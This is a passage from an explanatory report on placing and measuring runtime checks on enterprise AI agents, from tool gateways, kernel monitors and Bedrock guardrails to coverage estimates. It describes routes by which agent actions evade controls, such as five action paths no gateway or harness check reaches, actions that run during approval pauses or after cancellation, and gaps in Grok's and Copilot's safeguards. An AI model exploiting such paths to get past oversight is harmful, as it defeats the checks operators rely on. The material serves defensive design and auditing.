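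Kubernetes can also refuse an action at its destination. The paper's sample rule for agents that maintain servers forbids them to delete certain applications, reduce the number of running copies to zero, or change the system's own areas. Kubernetes applies the rule to every matching request, even if it bypassed the gateway. Podala Narasimha claims that the rule therefore holds even if an agent uses a stolen credential. That is true only if the credential belongs to another agent. The sample selects requests by the names of the agents' accounts, so it would not cover an agent using a human administrator's credential. The paper reports no measurements of how well the design works.

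The retailer can apply the same idea to refunds. If the payment system rejects any unapproved refund that would take an order's total refunds above €200, the limit applies however a request reaches that system.

A monitor in the operating system works at a lower level. In November 2026 the open-source project Kubewarden introduced Runtime Enforcer, which controls the programs that may run inside each container, an isolated package holding an application and its files. It uses eBPF, a feature for running small programs inside the core of Linux. Čermák and Krug (2026), in *Kubewarden is expanding into runtime security*, describe three phases:

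1. **Learn:** the software observes which programs the container runs and proposes a list of permitted ones.
2. **Monitor:** it reports programs that are not on the list but lets them run.
3. **Protect:** it blocks them.

This could stop a chatbot's container from opening a command shell, for example. But a list learned in November will omit legitimate programs that run only at year-end, so someone who knows the application should review the list.

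Operating-system monitors are hard to avoid because a program needs the operating system to open a file or a network connection. But they are poorly suited to most company rules. When an agent opens an encrypted connection to the payment system, the monitor can detect the connection but can't distinguish a €20 refund from a €2,000 one. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* accepts such monitors only as a backup to another kind of check.

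They can also bring in deployments that teams have forgotten or are reluctant to connect to the central system. Finneran (2026), in *Enchant Your AI and APIs with eBPF Magic*, showed how operating system hooks can intercept calls to AI models in Kubernetes without changing or restarting the applications, which is useful when nobody at the company still maintains them.

### Safeguards from one central cloud account

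Amazon now lets a company impose content checks on all its cloud accounts from a central one. The feature became generally available on 3 April 2026 and applies to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* and the related documentation describe these steps:

1. An administrator in the company's management account creates a guardrail, which can include content classifiers, forbidden topics, word lists and filters for personal data.
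2. The administrator saves it as a numbered version that other accounts can't change, and gives those accounts permission to use it.
3. The administrator writes a short policy file that names the guardrail and its version, and attaches the file to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account.
4. Every account below that point inherits the policy, and Bedrock applies the guardrail to prompts and answers in each model call.

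A development team can add its own guardrails but can't remove the central one. If the organisation, the account and the individual request each specify a guardrail, Bedrock applies all three and the strictest control takes precedence, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026).

One setting in the central policy can undo part of this protection. It determines whether Bedrock respects the tags developers use to mark which parts of a prompt need checking. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* says that under "selective", Bedrock doesn't check a system prompt that has no tags. Under "comprehensive", it checks everything. A tutorial from the preview period tells administrators to ignore developers' tags, but the sample code directly below sets the option to "honor", so anyone who copied it would have left untagged system prompts unchecked.

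The safeguards cover only Bedrock, and the administrator has to create a guardrail in each Amazon region where the company wants one. A company that also buys models elsewhere has to enforce its rules on those models some other way. The guardrails work on text, so they can't look up an order's earlier refunds. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) advertises that guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful content. The filter will still make errors even if a central account ensures that it runs on every covered call.

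### Why the AI notice belongs on the screen

When a gateway blocks a refund request, the payment system never receives it, which is enough to enforce the rule. A gateway can also add a notice such as "You are interacting with an AI system" to a chatbot's first answer, but the user might not see it. The software that displays the chat might cut off long answers, or it might show the field containing the answer and ignore the field containing the notice. The gateway's decision log would record that it added the notice even if the user never saw it.

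The retailer should therefore make the notice a fixed part of the chat window and use the same window for all 12 customer chatbots. The window can send a confirmation once it has displayed the notice, and the gateway can hold the first answer until that confirmation arrives. The disclosure rule would then depend on a record that the notice was displayed, which is better evidence than a record that it was sent. On a telephone line, the equivalent is an announcement that must finish playing before the conversation starts.

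The user interface is a bad place to restrict customers, however, because it runs on their devices. Someone with modest technical skill can edit a web page or send requests without using the page. The company would still need to check the €200 limit on its own systems, even if the page hid the refund button for larger amounts.

### Observing without intervening

For rules that depend on earlier actions, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design with five layers, or "planes". In the "reasoning plane", one component decides whether an action may go ahead, using the agent's plan, the session so far and the chain of people and agents who delegated the task. The network, the identity system, the machine on which the agent runs and the data systems make up the other four planes, which carry out the decision.

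Tallam distinguishes mediation from enforcement. In mediation, the deciding component evaluates a step and updates its record of the session, usually without delaying anything. In enforcement, it intervenes, for example by blocking an action, changing its arguments or sending it to a person for approval. Tallam argues that the component must observe every stage of an agent's work, from forming a plan to writing the log, even stages where it never intervenes.

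Suppose the retailer adds a rule that once an agent reads a customer's file, it may not email anyone outside the company for the rest of the session. An agent reads customer C-208's file and then emails a lamp supplier. Each action is allowed on its own. If the company checks only the email tool, because reading a file never needs blocking, the engine has no record that the agent read the file and allows the email.

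The same thing happens if the agent reads the file over a direct database connection that avoids the gateway. The bypass does no harm at that moment, but the engine later wrongly allows the email because its history doesn't include the read.

Such examples don't require the complete observation that Tallam argues for. A rule needs a record only of the events it mentions, and the company can get the refund total from payment records without observing the session. Complete observation is more useful for rules that haven't been written yet, because the company can test them on past sessions. Tallam acknowledges that few harnesses let outside software inspect an agent's plan, which makes complete observation difficult. The paper's prototype tests only the core of the policy engine, so there is no evidence yet of how the whole design performs with live agents.

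### From one rule file to many enforcement points

Once the retailer has checks in several places, it needs a way to keep them consistent. The usual approach is to keep one authoritative copy of the rules and distribute local copies:

1. An author changes a rule in the central store. A second person reviews the change, and automatic tests run.
2. The company's software packages the rules into a bundle, gives it a version number and signs it with a secret key.
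3. Each enforcement point downloads the bundle and verifies the signature. It also confirms that the version number is higher than its current one.
4. It switches to the new rules in a single step and keeps the old bundle.
5. From then on, it writes the new version number in every entry in its decision log.

The signature shows that the bundle came from the company and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the rules are right. The version number check stops an attacker from resending an old, validly signed bundle that had a looser limit. To undo a bad release, the company therefore republishes the old rules under a new version number.

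Existing delivery systems can handle much of this. Kubewarden, for instance, distributes its policies through the same kind of registry that companies already use for container images, as Čermák and Krug explain. Local copies let an enforcement point keep working when it can't reach the central store, but they may go out of date. Each copy needs a maximum age, which should be shorter for rules about refunds than for rules about meeting summaries.

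### Dry runs and staged release

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes log-only mode, AgentCore's version of a dry run. An administrator can set it for one rule or for a whole policy engine. The engine counts the requests on which a new rule would have changed the result. When the count looks acceptable, an administrator makes the rule active, and can return it to log-only mode if it causes trouble. The engine's setting overrides the setting for each rule, so switching the engine to log-only mode stops every rule on that gateway from blocking requests.

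AWS calls a sustained count of zero a sign that the new rule won't block current traffic, but a rule with a misspelt tool name also produces zero, because it never applies to anything. The company should send a test request that the rule ought to refuse and confirm that the count rises.

The count can also miss the effect of replacing a rule. Suppose the retailer wants to lower its limit from €200 to €150. It adds a "permit" rule for refunds up to €150 in log-only mode and leaves the €200 rule active. The engine reports no changed decisions, because the old rule still allows everything the new one would. When the retailer removes the old rule, refunds between €150 and €200 fail. Testing a "forbid" rule for unapproved refunds above €150 would have counted the refunds that the lower limit would block.

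After the dry run, the company should release the rule in stages, perhaps to one chatbot for a day, then to the other customer chatbots, and then everywhere. This limits the damage from a mistake. With Bedrock's central safeguards, for example, a malformed guardrail identifier in the policy file makes all Bedrock calls fail in every account to which the policy applies. AWS advises attaching a policy to a few accounts first and inspecting the combined rules that representative accounts receive.

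### Central rules, local rules and exceptions

A central rule should normally set a minimum that local teams can tighten but not loosen. In Cedar, this means writing central limits as "forbid" rules. If the central team wrote only a "permit" rule for refunds up to €200, a local team could add another for refunds up to €500, and the engine would allow a €500 refund.

Applying the strictest rule works for prohibitions and limits, but it doesn't settle conflicts between required additions. If the central team and the chatbot team each require an AI notice in their own words, the customer sees both notices under the strictest combination, so one team has to be in charge of the wording.

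Some local needs do justify a looser rule for a while. Suppose the returns team wants a €300 limit for the weeks after Christmas. Since a "permit" rule can't override the central prohibition, the exception has to go inside it:

```cedar
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"issue_refund",
    resource is Order
)
when { context.amount > 20000 && !context.approved }
unless {
    principal == Agent::"returns-chatbot" &&
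    context.amount <= 30000 &&
    context.now < datetime("2027-01-11")
};
```

The rule forbids unapproved refunds above €200, except refunds of up to €300 by the returns chatbot before 11 January 2027. The exception does not itself permit these refunds, so the team's own "permit" rule must also allow refunds of up to €300. The central store should record who approved the exception and why.

Cedar has no clock, so the enforcement point has to supply the time. If it doesn't, Cedar can't evaluate the date condition and ignores the whole rule for the chatbot's refunds between €200 and €300, so the exception would continue after its end date. Cedar would still block refunds above €300, because it rejects the exception on the amount before it needs the date. A test after 11 January would reveal the problem.

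Bedrock's central policies let an administrator exclude particular models from a guardrail, but the policy syntax has no field for an end date. The company needs a separate reminder or a scheduled job to remove the exclusion.

### When deployments run different versions

For some time after each release, deployments will apply different versions of the rules. According to AWS, a change to an AgentCore policy takes effect within a few seconds. Local copies elsewhere can take much longer to update. A batch job that loads its rules when it starts may use the old version all night, and a laptop may miss the update for two weeks because it is switched off.

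Suppose version 41 of the retailer's rules has a refund limit of €200 and version 42 lowers it to €150. If the web chat uses version 42 while the telephone bot still uses version 41, a customer who is refused €180 in the chat might get it by phone. The company can probably accept this for an hour, but it should set a deadline after which the payment system refuses requests from any enforcement point with the old version.

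The order of changes matters when a rule needs a new field. If version 42 also blocks refunds on orders with a fraud hold, but some enforcement points don't yet send the fraud-hold field, Cedar will ignore the new "forbid" rule at those points. The company should first update all the enforcement points to send the field, confirm in the logs that it arrives, and then release the rule. To retire a field, it should first remove any rule that uses it.

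### Where the retailer's checks go

| Group | Main placement | Additional controls | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 customer chatbots | Tool gateway for refunds; model gateway for answers; chat window or phone announcement for the AI notice | Refund limit in the payment system | The judge's errors on answers |
| 9 internal agents | Tool gateway | Network rules that close other routes; the harness passes on the user's original request | Tools with direct connections, until the company moves them |
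| 5 batch jobs | Tool gateway | A list of permitted programs; doubtful actions wait for staff | Old rules in jobs that are already running |
| 6 coding assistants | Operating-system limits in a container or remote machine that the company manages | Limits in the code store and servers | Anything a developer runs outside that machine |
| 8 assistants in bought software | The supplier's settings and hooks, where they exist | Checks on the company's own systems; contract terms | Most of what happens inside the product |

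A tool gateway alone would not be enough for the coding assistants, because much of their work is editing files and running commands on the machine itself. Ableidinger (2026) points out in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent on a laptop typically inherits everything its user can reach, including files, the network and credentials in memory. Moving the assistant to a separate machine gives the company a place to restrict that access. It also avoids the problem that eBPF monitors don't work on ordinary Windows laptops.

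For bought software, the best case is a product that calls the customer's checker before each action. Before an agent uses a tool, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, can call Microsoft's security product, Defender, or a different checker that the customer connects (Microsoft, 2026). Copilot Studio sends the checker the user's prompt, the chat history and the tool's input values, so the retailer could apply its own refund rule.

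The hook gives the checker one second to reply, and in the original design described by Microsoft, the agent proceeds if no answer arrives. Customers can now configure this timeout behavior, according to the security vendor Pangea, and the retailer should choose to block unanswered calls that would move money. According to Pangea's documentation, the checker can only allow or block a tool call. It can't remove a card number from the arguments or inspect what the tool returns.

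Many products have no such hook, so the retailer can check only the requests that an assistant makes to the retailer's own systems, such as its customer database. The meeting assistant in the video-call product may make no such requests, because it processes the call and writes its summary entirely within the vendor's service. The retailer can use the settings the vendor offers, such as one that turns off automatic emails, and write the remaining rules into its contract with the vendor.

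*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* gives a usable list of demands: a check that finishes before any action takes effect, the power to block or change the action, enough information to judge it, an option to refuse it when the checker doesn't respond, and a log the customer can export. The retailer should also demand notice before the vendor changes the model or its instructions. It could reasonably accept a meeting assistant without all of these terms, but it should not buy an assistant that can email customers or change their orders unless the vendor agrees to all of them.

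## Measuring how much AI activity reaches a check

Coverage is the share of AI activity that reaches an enforcement point. Measuring it requires a second count from a source other than the gateway's decision log, because requests that bypass the gateway never appear in that log. The second count could come from a list of deployments, a supplier's bill, or the operating system's record of what a program did.

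Coverage also depends on whether it is counted in deployments or requests. The retailer routes 26 of its 40 deployments (the chatbots, internal agents and batch jobs) through its gateways, or 65%. Those 26 handle 940,000 of the 1,000,000 daily requests, or 94%. A manager told only "94% coverage" would not know that 14 deployments are outside the gateways. Neither percentage measures the share of rule violations that reach a check.

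### Finding the deployments

No single record lists every place where a company uses AI, so the search has to combine several.

| Records | What they reveal | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Connections from company machines to known model suppliers | Assistants that run inside a vendor's service; phones on their own connection |
| Billing | Model charges in cloud accounts, supplier invoices, expense claims | Free tools; AI features in a subscription the company already pays for |
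| Identity | Sign-ins to AI services with a company account; access keys issued to agents | Personal accounts; agents that use an employee's login |
| Purchasing | Contracts for software with AI features | Features the vendor adds later; tools a team writes itself |

For example, the retailer's meeting assistant should appear in the purchasing records, but the network records show only an ordinary connection to the video-call vendor. A developer's script for sorting supplier emails has no contract, but its model calls appear on a cloud bill.

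Two incomplete lists can also give a rough estimate of how many deployments both miss, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose network records show 36 deployments and billing records show 35, with 28 on both lists. The billing records include 28 of the 36 deployments in the network records, or about 78%. If they include the same share of all deployments, there are about 45 in total. The two lists together contain 43, so about two are missing, and coverage of deployments is 26 of 45, or 58%. The true total is probably higher, because a free tool on an employee's own phone appears in neither set of records.

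AI inventories can be incomplete or inaccurate even when the law requires them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, although the law required one every year, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. It published its first inventory in March 2026, listing seven uses.

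### What surveys say about unregistered AI

Most figures on unregistered AI, or "shadow AI", come from companies that sell products or advice for controlling it. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In the previous year, 82% of respondents had discovered AI agents they had not known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% said they were highly confident in their view of the agents they had.

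The unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting (51%), followed by AI platforms with custom assistants and plugins (47%), bought software with built-in automation (40%) and developers' own workflows (40%). A search of purchasing records alone would miss many of these agents. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, so some of the unknown agents may have been abandoned while their credentials still worked. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, conducted with the identity company Strata, 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents.

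Surveys of employees give widely varying results, partly because they ask different questions:

- Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries. Between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*.
- The consultancy KPMG, in KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), reports that 44% of employees had used AI in ways that broke company policy. This can include misuse of an approved tool.
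- The security publication Cybernews asked more than 1,000 US employees about tools their companies had not approved. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* gives the result as 59% overall and 93% among executives and senior managers.

*Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) reports that 67% of users in Verizon's 2026 breach report reached AI services from company devices through non-company accounts. Verizon also sells security services. Source code was the most common type of data these users submitted. Identity records don't capture this use because it doesn't involve signing in with a company account, but the connections should still appear in a managed laptop's network records.

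None of these percentages measures the share of requests that reach a check. A company that found one forgotten script counts the same toward the 82% as a company that found 500 agents. The security company Akamai estimates that nearly half of enterprise AI use happens outside corporate security, but an average across companies is a poor guide to any one company. The surveys give companies good reason to search for unsanctioned AI, but they don't replace that search. Among breached organisations that had an AI policy, only 34% regularly audited for unsanctioned AI, according to a Ponemon Institute study sponsored by IBM (2025).

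Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* argues that security teams treat unknown agents as an inventory problem when the deeper problem is coverage. Even if an agent is on the list and sends its tool calls through a gateway, much of what it does may bypass that gateway.

### How many kinds of action a control can reach

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured how much of a single agent's activity reaches a check. They listed 15 "action paths", the routes by which a model's decision can lead to an effect. The paths include calling a tool over the network, calling a tool on the same machine, starting another program, opening a direct network connection, and delegating work to another agent. They then worked out which paths a control could check from each of eight placements, including one with no control. The other seven are variations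 on three of the five places for checks (the gateway, the harness and the operating system).

| Placement | Always checked | Blocked outright | Depends on the set-up | Neither checked nor blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for network tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with other outgoing connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool calls also sent through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
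| The harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission system plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five paths escape every placement above the kernel:

- file and network operations that a tool inside the harness performs directly
- contact with a helper program on the same machine
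- tasks that the agent hands to a scheduler to run later
- programs that keep running after the tool call that started them has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining placements above the kernel gives a company more information about each action without extending the checks to more paths. For instance, the permission system already checks the path that a plain gateway checks, and the gateway adds the full text of the request. Their conclusion is right about checked paths but slightly understates the protection. According to their table, combining the permission system with the strictest gateway arrangement would leave only the five paths above with neither a check nor a block, compared with nine or seven for either one alone. Four others would depend on the set-up.

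The number of paths is also a poor guide to the number of actions. If the returns chatbot has only network tools, all its actions may take one path, in which case the plain gateway covers them all. A coding assistant that edits files and starts programs could use most of the 15 paths in an afternoon.

### Comparing decisions with an independent record

Toyoda and colleagues also tested real products, in four steps:

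1. They set up an agent's harness, the control under test, and a separate sensor that records operations in the kernel.
2. They sent an action that the control's rules had to refuse, and continued only if the control refused it and logged the refusal. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would have seemed to miss everything.
3. They replayed 15 fixed actions through the harness. No model took part, so every run was identical.
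4. They compared the control's decision records with the sensor's. An action that took effect without a decision counted as bypassed. For each action the control said it had denied, they confirmed that the kernel showed no trace of it.

The 15 actions are different from the 15 paths. Seven of the actions were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read credentials.

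| Control | Tool calls checked | Other actions checked |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for network tool calls (two products) | Those sent over the network | None |
| Gateway for all tool calls | All 7 | None, but a network rule blocked 2 |
| Harness permission system, with or without a gateway | All 7 | None |
| ActPlane, a control in the kernel | None | 7 of 8 |

The kernel result is much worse than one would expect from the 13 paths in the first table. ActPlane can check an operation only where its developers have attached a hook. It had no hook for the tool calls and missed one kind of network message, so 8 of the 15 actions went unchecked. It was also hard to install, since it failed to load on two other kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

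The two sets of gaps barely overlap. A permission system that checked the seven tool calls, together with ActPlane, would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend such a combination but did not run it. It would still be weaker than that count implies, because a kernel control has so little information about an action's purpose.

The tests used only four of the 15 paths, so the predictions for the other 11 are based on analysis alone. The list of paths may also be incomplete, because the team compiled it in discussion with two AI models. "Checked" means only that the action reached an enforcement point, so a gateway that allowed every refund would score as well as one that applied the limit correctly.

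The method is still more useful to a buyer than a vendor's claim of "full visibility", because it produces a list of actions that the product failed to check. The retailer could apply the same idea without a kernel sensor by comparing the refunds in its payment records with the refund decisions in its gateway log. Any refund that appears only in the payment records bypassed the gateway, unless the gateway failed to log it.

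### When an approval pauses only part of the work

An action can also escape a check because of timing. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested what happens in six open-source agent-building kits when a run is waiting for approval, is cancelled, or exceeds a time limit. The kits were LangGraph (Python and JavaScript versions), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan used small scripted workflows without a model, so each result reflects the kit's own code.

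| Control | Failure | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Another action in the same step takes effect while the run waits | All five kits that offer approval before an action |
| Resuming after approval | An action from before the pause runs a second time | Both versions of LangGraph |
| Cancellation | An action takes effect after the kit reports that the run has stopped | All six, for at least some tools |
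| Time limit | An action takes effect after the software reports a timeout | Both versions of LangGraph; Microsoft Agent Framework |

CrewAI is missing from the approval row because it asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

Suppose the returns chatbot proposes a €300 refund and, in the same step, an email telling the customer the money is on its way. The refund waits for a staff member's approval, but the email goes out at once. If the staff member rejects the refund, the company has already promised money it won't send. Faster review wouldn't prevent this, because the email goes out before the kit returns control to the software that could deliver the staff member's decision.

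Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find the limits of this problem. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval step took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval step did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step. An approval therefore holds back the actions that come after it but doesn't pause the whole agent.

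Khan then gave live models three tasks likely to produce this pattern. In 215 of 1,200 LangGraph runs, an action took effect during the pause. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, 19% for Llama 3.3 70B, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for the DeepSeek model. Every time a model proposed the two actions together, the second took effect during the pause. GPT-4o had similar rates in LlamaIndex and in the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

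These rates greatly overstate how often the failure would occur in ordinary customer service, because Khan chose the tasks to expose it. On the τ-Bench tasks, models mostly batched their lookups and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches of tool calls that included an action needing approval also included a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o sometimes proposed two changes at once. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, but no user in them described an action bypassing the check during an approval. The models are no longer current, but the defect is in the kits, so a newer model avoids it only as long as it doesn't propose such actions together.

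### Making a forgotten check fail safely

Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that must release each action before the tool performs it. A wrapper, a short piece of code around each tool, requests the release. SoundGate holds actions that need approval and blocks rejected actions, repeated actions and any action from a cancelled run. In the 1,200 live runs, no action that had to go through SoundGate took effect during a pause.

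This works only for tools that have the wrapper. Khan compares several ways to deal with a developer who forgets it:

| Arrangement | What happens to a tool without the wrapper |
|---|---|
| Wrappers alone | It acts unchecked, and nobody notices |
| Automatic scan of the code | The scan catches direct calls, but can miss tools that the program selects while running and calls inside outside libraries |
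| An operating-system rule that allows network connections only to SoundGate | Its network connection fails with an error; local files and programs are still open to it |
| Further rules for files, local connections and shared memory | Those actions fail too |

Only the operating-system rules make a forgotten check fail closed. If a developer forgets the wrapper, the new tool doesn't work, which usually becomes clear the first time anyone runs it, and the developer has to fix it. With wrappers alone, the unwrapped tool seems to work perfectly. In Khan's test of the last arrangement, the rules blocked all three local routes that an unwrapped tool could otherwise use.

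The retailer can get much of this protection from measures it already has. On machines the company controls, blocking other outgoing connections and keeping the payment password behind the gateway also make a forgotten connection produce a visible error. SoundGate can't recall a payment it has already released, and it can't detect whether the person who approved it was paying attention.

### Grok: one rule, several ways in

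In January 2026, many users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. During one 24-hour period, Grok users on X generated about 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, by an outside researcher's count in Matthews (2026). People could reach the image tools in several ways, and xAI's restrictions did not apply to all of them.

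| Way of reaching Grok | After the first restriction, 9 January | After the second announcement, 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Public reply to Grok on X | Paying subscribers only | X announced a block on such edits for all users |
| Editing controls on X itself | Still open to free users | Free users could still edit images the next day |
| Separate Grok app and website | Still open without a subscription | Not mentioned in the announcement; a researcher could still produce nudity on the website |

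TechSpot reported that xAI's first restriction on Grok images covered only public replies, so a free user refused there could still use the editing controls on X. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted at the time that the separate Grok app was unaffected.

Matthews reports that after the second announcement, Paul Bouchaud of the non-profit AI Forensics said Grok's website still produced images that Grok on X would not. That difference is strong evidence of a gap in coverage. The edits that reporters could still make on X are harder to interpret. They may have bypassed the new check, the check may have run and wrongly allowed them, or X may not have finished installing it. Only the company's records could show which of these happened.

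If X had measured coverage by public replies alone, the first restriction would have looked complete. A company that adds a safeguard after a scandal should therefore list every route to the same model or tool and test each one before announcing a fix.

### Copilot: one policy, two missing folders

The same month, a rule failed in a product that customers had configured correctly. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat can search and summarise a user's email, and administrators can set a data-loss-prevention policy that excludes messages labelled "Confidential". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that the policy failed for messages in Sent Items and Drafts. Other folders appear to have been unaffected.

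Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. According to Microsoft's notice, quoted by Windows Central, Copilot summarised messages even though they had a label and a policy was in place, so the customers had not made a mistake.

The harm may have been limited. DIGIT reports that Microsoft told the BBC that the emails were ones the user had written, and that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that whole threads were exposed, including quoted incoming messages. But the policy was meant to keep labelled text away from Copilot even when the user could read it, and it failed.

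An administrator who tested the policy with one labelled message in the inbox would have seen it work. Coverage of this rule therefore has to include each place the data may be, as well as each user and application. Customers could not have found the cause, because the faulty code ran in Microsoft's service. They could only place a labelled message in each folder, ask Copilot about it, and report any failure.

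### From coverage to violations stopped

A check stops a violation only if the violation reaches it, the check detects it, and the denial holds, meaning that the action really doesn't take effect. If *v* is the share of violations that reach a check, *d* the share of those that the check detects, and *h* the share of denials that hold, then:

share of violations stopped = *v* × *d* × *h*

Suppose the retailer has 1,000 violations a day, 94% of them reach a check, the check detects 90% of those, and 99% of denials block the action. The system then stops 0.94 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 84%, of violations. Of the roughly 162 that get through, 60 never reach a check, 94 reach a check that misses them, and about eight take effect despite a denial.

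This calculation uses the coverage of requests, 94%, as if it were the coverage of violations. The two are equal only if violations are equally common in checked and unchecked traffic. If *q* is the share of requests that reach a check, and violations are *r* times as common in the unchecked traffic, then:

*v* = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*)

| Violation rate in unchecked traffic, relative to checked traffic | Violations that reach a check | Violations stopped |
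|---|---|---|
| The same | 94% | 84% |
| 5 times as high | 76% | 68% |
| 10 times as high | 61% | 54% |
| 20 times as high | 44% | 39% |

The unchecked 6% is likely to have a higher rate because it includes the retailer's six coding assistants, which run commands with a developer's access. One request to such an assistant can also lead to many actions. If each of the 60,000 unchecked requests led to 20 actions and each checked request led to one, the gateways would check only 940,000 of 2,140,000 actions, or 44%.

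When an AI system refuses a request, people also look for another way to get it done, as free users of Grok could by leaving the public replies. A stricter gateway can therefore raise the violation rate elsewhere. For example, if an approved assistant refuses to process a customer list, an employee may paste the list into a free chatbot, and the gateway will still log the refusal as a success.

Unregistered tools often lack other safeguards too, since nobody responsible for security has set them up. In the 2026 edition of IBM's breach study, the share of security incidents that involved shadow AI more than doubled in a year, to 43%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. All 602 organisations in the sample had suffered a breach (IBM, 2026), so the figure doesn't give the risk for a typical company. Some of the increase may reflect wider use of AI, or investigators who now look for it. The increase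 suggests that the unchecked share of AI activity matters more than its size implies, but it doesn't give a value for *r*.

Unchecked traffic can also be safer than average. Most of the eight assistants in bought software may do nothing riskier than summarise meetings. The retailer can roughly estimate *r* by exporting a sample of the unchecked activity, where the product allows it, and running the same checks on it. Staff would then review the flagged items in this sample and in a similar sample of checked traffic.

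The estimate is worth making because it determines what to improve next. Suppose the retailer has the budget either to raise detection from 90% to 95% with a better judge model or to connect half of the unchecked traffic to a gateway.

| Violation rate in unchecked traffic | Stopped now | With the better judge | With half the unchecked traffic connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as in checked traffic | 84% | 88% | 86% |
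| 10 times as high | 54% | 57% | 72% |

The better judge catches more violations if they are evenly spread, but connecting more traffic catches far more if they are concentrated. All of these percentages give each violation the same weight, although a single upload of the customer database could do more harm than a year of rude replies. The retailer should therefore calculate coverage separately for each rule, starting with the rules whose violations would do the most harm.

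Coverage will differ a lot between rules. The rule that chatbots must not claim to be human needs a check on every answer, so its coverage depends on how many chatbots send their answers through the model gateway. If the payment system enforces the refund limit, that rule can get close to full coverage with much less effort, even when some agents are unregistered.

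## What central checking costs: delay, outages and compromise

A company becomes more dependent on shared checks as it sends more of its AI activity through them. Each request has to wait for its check. If the gateway goes down, all 26 of the retailer's deployments behind it may go down too. An attacker who takes over the gateway gains access to everything it can reach.

### Policy engines are fast, but refusals take time

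Comparing an amount with a limit takes a computer almost no time. Khan measured this for SoundGate, the program that holds agents' actions until it releases them, and found that the decision took about 0.0003 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time needed to send the request and get an answer on the same machine. Palumbo and colleagues took similar measurements for FORGE, which must also check the session's history.

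| Measurement | Load | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, inside the monitor | 32 agents at once | Median 0.19 ms |
| FORGE, from the agent's side | 32 agents at once | Median 0.72 ms |
| SoundGate, local connection | 20,000 requests, one after another | Median 0.05 ms; 1% took over 0.2 ms |
| SoundGate, in customer-service tasks | 20 approved changes | Median 1.1 ms; longest 3.3 ms |

A gateway in another city would add the time the request spends travelling, which could easily exceed all of these figures.

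Capacity is unlikely to be a problem either. The retailer's 1,000,000 daily requests average about 12 a second, or 230 checks a second if each request leads to 20 actions. FORGE made about 24,000 decisions a second when its developers replayed recorded requests, though the session history stayed fixed during that test, which made the work easier. SoundGate made about 12,000 a second while saving each decision to disk.

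Whole tasks slowed down by much more than these delays can explain. The table gives FORGE's effect on the average time per task.

| Tasks | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 67.1 s | 70.7 s |
| Retail customer service | 63.8 s | 63.6 s |
| Questions about drug side effects | 59.4 s | 67.3 s |
| AgentDojo, rules on the source of each argument | 5.9 s | 7.7 s |
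| AgentDojo, no consequential action after reading untrusted text | 5.9 s | 10.2 s |

Much of the extra time comes from what the agent does after a refusal. In the drug test, an agent that queried the database without approval had to read the refusal, request approval and try again, and each step required another model call. These steps also raised the average cost of a run from 5.9 to 7.1 US cents. On AgentDojo, the rules on argument sources raised the median time by only about 6% but the mean by 30%, so a minority of runs must have slowed down a lot. In SoundGate's customer-service test, where every change was approved immediately, the checks did not measurably lengthen tasks, which took 30 to 40 seconds.

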